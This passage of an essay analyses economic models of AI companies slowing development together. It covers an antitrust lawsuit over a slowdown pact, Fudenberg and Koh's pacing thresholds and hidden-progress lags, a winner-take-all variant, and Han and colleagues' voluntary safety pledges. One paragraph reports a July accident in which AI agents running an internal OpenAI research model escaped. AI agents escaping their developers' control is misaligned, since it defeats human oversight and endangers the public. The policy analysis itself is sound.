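Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. They also cite the July statement, whose signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally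 slow" development.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements endorsing a slowdown. These statements are too vague to hold any company to a slower pace, yet the plaintiffs say they amount to an illegal agreement. A detailed contract with penalties would slow the companies down much more effectively, but it would also be much stronger evidence against them.

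Critics have also questioned the motives behind the proposal. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep its lead. A slowdown that let weaker companies catch up would be harder to explain as self-interest.

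### A race in which firms can change speed

Companies might slow down without a law or a contract if each expected the others to respond to what it did. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh start from Amodei's essay and ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down in this way.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A year of racing adds 1 to a firm's capability. Safety, which stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

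There is no risk as long as safety keeps up with the more capable firm. If that firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the yearly rate of disasters, can rise as the gap between capability and safety widens. During a pause, existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's profit at any moment is

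e^(αx − βy),

where x is its own capability, y is its rival's, and α is larger than β. A firm's own progress therefore raises its profit more than equal progress by its rival lowers it. If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, meaning that they advance at speed g alongside safety, their profits grow at g(α − β).

### When both firms prefer to pace

Suppose that both firms start level with safety, and that the hazard is a constant λ whenever they are ahead of it. Let r be the rate at which they discount future profits. Measured in years of current profit, pacing forever is worth

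1/[r − g(α − β)],

and racing forever is worth

1/[r + λ − (α − β)].

The hazard has the same effect as extra discounting, because each year brings a chance that all later profits will disappear. Pacing is worth more to both firms if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down together. If g is 0.5 and profits grow at 0.1 a year when both firms race, pacing halves this growth to 0.05. Pacing is then better for both firms if the yearly hazard exceeds 5 per cent.

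With a discount rate of 15 per cent, for example, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit, while racing is worth 14.3 years if the hazard is 2 per cent and 7.7 years if it is 8 per cent. The discount rate affects these figures but not the 5 per cent threshold.

Firms are less willing to slow down when racing makes their profits grow quickly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if racing firms nearly tripled their profits each year (a growth rate of 1), both would prefer racing until the hazard reached 0.5 a year, or a 39 per cent chance of disaster within 12 months. However, these firms lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would be more willing to slow down.

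### Why racing can continue when both would rather pace

Both firms may prefer pacing and still end up racing. The example needs separate values for α and β to show when this happens, so let α be 0.2 and β be 0.1.

| Yearly hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% | Only racing |
| Between the two thresholds | 5% to 10% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% | Only pacing |

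Below 5 per cent, pacing can't last. A firm that starts to race will earn at least as much as if both had raced from the start, whatever its rival does, and that is more than it would earn by pacing.

When the hazard is between 5 and 10 per cent, the firms are in a trust game. If one firm stops pacing, the other sees it immediately and races too, so the first gains no lasting lead. At a hazard of 8 per cent, stopping would reduce the value of the first firm's future from 10 years of profit to 7.7. But if a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens, it does best to race as well.

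The higher threshold comes from the cost of slowing down alone. Suppose a firm is level with safety and slightly ahead of a rival that always races. It can avoid all risk for a while by pacing until the rival catches up. But pacing slows its progress from 1 to 0.5, which reduces its profit growth by 0.10 a year. If the rival also slowed down, the firm would recover 0.05 of this, because it would face a weaker competitor. Slowing down alone therefore costs twice as much as slowing down together, and is worth it only if the hazard is above 10 per cent.

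A firm that is level with or behind a racing rival can't reduce the risk, because the risk depends only on the more capable firm. For the same reason, the size of a catastrophe did not affect the decision in Tan's model of two states.

For the same reason, the leader slows down first. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down or stops, sometimes after a short final sprint, while the follower races until it catches up. An equal slowdown would protect Anthropic's position, but a leader that wanted pacing to last would have to accept losing its lead.

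The firms also have to start pacing soon enough. With a hazard of 8 per cent, two equal firms already ahead of safety will pause only if safety can catch up in less than about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, the growth they would miss and the risk they would still face during the pause make racing more attractive. A company that waits until the danger is obvious may no longer want to pause.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the companies have to slow down less. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two thresholds fall to 2 and 4 per cent. Governments could therefore encourage restraint by paying for safety research, even if they could not limit the companies' speed.

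Fudenberg and Koh show that, with a more general profit function, the threat of racing forever after any violation can sustain permanent pacing, provided that the hazard never rises above the higher threshold. But each firm must prefer pacing to racing at every level of capability it will reach, so either firm can end the arrangement if it expects to do better in a race.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

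These results assume that each firm can see its rival's progress as it happens. But companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival learns of the capability only when the firm deploys it.

If cheating takes two years to detect, a firm that secretly races while its rival moves at half racing speed gains a lead worth one year of racing before the rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can't go any faster than the cheater, so the cheater keeps its lead and the extra profit until a disaster occurs.

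In the example, with a hazard of 6 per cent, pacing survives only if the lag is less than about 2.1 years. With a hazard of 8 per cent, it survives a lag of up to about 8 years, because a race is less attractive even to a company that cheats. If the hazard is above the higher threshold, pacing can survive any lag. These periods are long because the example describes a slow industry. If every rate in it were ten times as high, including the hazard, the limit of 2.1 years would shrink to about 11 weeks.

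Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag if they reported on models that a company hadn't yet released. According to The Straits Times, METR published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Outsiders could hardly have learned this from Anthropic's products. But evaluators make pacing more stable only if a company's rivals learn enough from them to notice if it breaks away. Anthropic would benefit from its own openness mainly if OpenAI and Google were equally open with it.

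OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Diario TI reports that Pachocki has admitted perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. A rival could therefore use the figures as a rough sign that OpenAI was keeping to an agreed pace, but not as proof.

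Withholding AI models from the public could make the problem worse. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Anthropic has paused general releases while continuing small-scale research. Holding a model back can prevent misuse, but it also widens the gap between what a company has and what its rivals can see.

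The accident in July shows that hidden capabilities can do harm before a firm deploys them, which the model assumes they cannot. About 95 per cent of the agents that escaped were running an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight. A company that races in secret can therefore endanger everyone before its rivals have a chance to respond.

The case for openness here rests on different assumptions from the 2013 model, where teams' knowledge of one another's capabilities often made a race more dangerous. Teams in that model choose their precautions only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other for as long as the race lasts, and a small lead does not decide it.

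### What a final prize would change

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, no firm ever wins the race. A firm that falls behind keeps earning profits, and the leader's only reward is higher profits. This describes competition for customers fairly well, but not a contest in which the first superintelligence determines whose values shape the future.

The following example, which isn't in their paper, adds a finish line. Suppose two equal firms are level with safety and would reach superintelligence after five years of racing. The first to reach it gets everything, worth 1, and the other gets nothing. For simplicity, the firms ignore profits along the way and don't discount the future. If both pace at a speed of 0.5, they arrive after ten years with no risk, and each has an even chance of being first.

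With a hazard of 8 per cent a year, a firm that races for five years has a 67 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. If both race, each therefore expects about 0.34, compared with 0.50 if both pace. But if one firm starts racing and the other immediately follows, the first stays slightly ahead until the finish and wins if there is no disaster. It therefore expects 0.67, and its rival expects nothing.

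The hazard that supported pacing when profits continued now creates a prisoner's dilemma, even though each firm notices at once if the other breaks away. Pacing becomes stable only if the hazard exceeds about 14 per cent a year, and at that level a disaster during the race is more likely than not.

A leader would also have much less reason to wait for its follower. In the original model, a leader gives up some profit when its rival catches up, but with a finish line it would give up an almost certain victory for an even chance of winning. The threat of racing forever deters cheating in the original model, but it would have no effect on a firm that has already won.

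Pacing would be easier to sustain if luck meant that the firm in front didn't always win, because a firm would then gain from breaking away only if doing so raised its chance of finishing first above 75 per cent. A rival that noticed immediately could probably prevent that, but a firm that raced in secret for a year might well succeed. Openness therefore still helps as long as a small lead isn't decisive.

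Sharing the prize would also help. If the winner had to give the loser slightly more than a quarter of it, whatever the loser had done, a firm that broke away would expect no more than the 0.50 it gets by pacing. A pact to slow down and a promise to share could therefore work better together than either would alone, but the companies would still need a way to make the winner share.

OpenAI's leaders write that they believe in a market where "many companies can succeed" (quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). If they are right, the original model is the better guide. But a company whose AI could rapidly build its own successors might turn a lead of a few weeks into a permanent one. Amodei's waiting period addresses this danger by making a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The company would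 then find it harder to pull away from rivals a few months behind, so the race would stay closer to one in which nobody wins outright.

Slowing down together would require every serious competitor to wait. Amodei wants tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, so that an American slowdown doesn't let China overtake. China Daily, quoted by Tom's Hardware, argued that a safety framework that excludes China "is not quite global". American companies that fear a Chinese victory more than one another's might still be unable to slow down unless the American and Chinese governments agree on something like a moratorium.

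### Voluntary pledges with penalties

The only penalty in Fudenberg and Koh's model is that a rival starts to race, which is dangerous for everyone. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues study a more direct penalty, which slows down developers that break a safety pledge.

They model a population of 100 developers that compete in pairs and tend to copy strategies that do well. Each race lasts about 100 rounds. The two developers share an income of 4 per round, and the prize for finishing first is 10,000. Developing safely costs 1 per round. A developer that ignores safety avoids this cost and moves 1.5 times as fast, but may lose all its gains in a disaster.

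As in the related model by Cimpeanu and colleagues, developers need a push towards safety only in a middle range, where the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, developers as a group earn more by ignoring safety.

Before each race, the two developers can commit to safety, and the pledge takes effect only if both agree. Each developer follows one of five strategies:

- It refuses to commit and ignores safety.
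- It refuses to commit but develops safely anyway.
- It commits and then cheats.
- It commits and keeps its word, but never punishes a cheat.
- It commits, keeps its word and punishes a partner that cheats.

Developers that follow either of the last two strategies ignore safety if their partner refuses to commit, so a developer can't take advantage of a careful rival by refusing.

In the main examples, punishment reduces the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. In one version, the punisher's speed falls only from 1 to 0.7, so it still moves faster than the cheat. In another, the punisher's speed falls to zero. The researchers also tested an outside institution that punishes cheats without slowing their partners.

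When the risk was low, most developers openly refused to commit, which was best for the group. When the risk was in the lower part of the middle range, developers that kept their pledges and punished those that broke theirs became the most common. At higher risks, even developers that made no pledge mostly developed safely. Results were similar when an institution enforced the pledges, though a weaker penalty was less effective in the middle range.

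Han and colleagues compared voluntary pledges with a system that punished all unsafe development, whether or not the developer had pledged to be safe. When punishment was effective and punishers lost little by imposing it, the system also suppressed risks that were worth taking. Much unsafe development survived in the middle range of risk when punishers lost more. Voluntary pledges reduced both problems, although some developers still broke their pledges when punishers had a lot to lose. A regulator using pledges also wouldn't need to know in advance how dangerous the technology was.

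But this advantage depends on the assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If an unsafe superintelligence could kill everyone, a company that honestly refused to join would be as dangerous as one that joined and cheated. Allowing it to refuse would no longer be a harmless way to protect innovation, and a compulsory rule, like the law Amodei wants, would make more sense.

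The results also come from simulations of paired developers, not from experiments with real companies. If a pledge among five companies took effect only when all five agreed, one refusal would block it. If it took effect with only four, those four would have to decide whether to stay careful while the fifth moved ahead.

It is also unclear how AI companies could slow down one that broke the agreement. Han and colleagues suggest damaging its public reputation, or leaving enforcement to a body such as the European Union. They also argue that companies could use ordinary contracts, without the elaborate legal arrangements a windfall clause would need. But in the United States, a contract that let OpenAI and Google punish Anthropic for developing AI too quickly could expose all three to an antitrust lawsuit unless the government exempted them.
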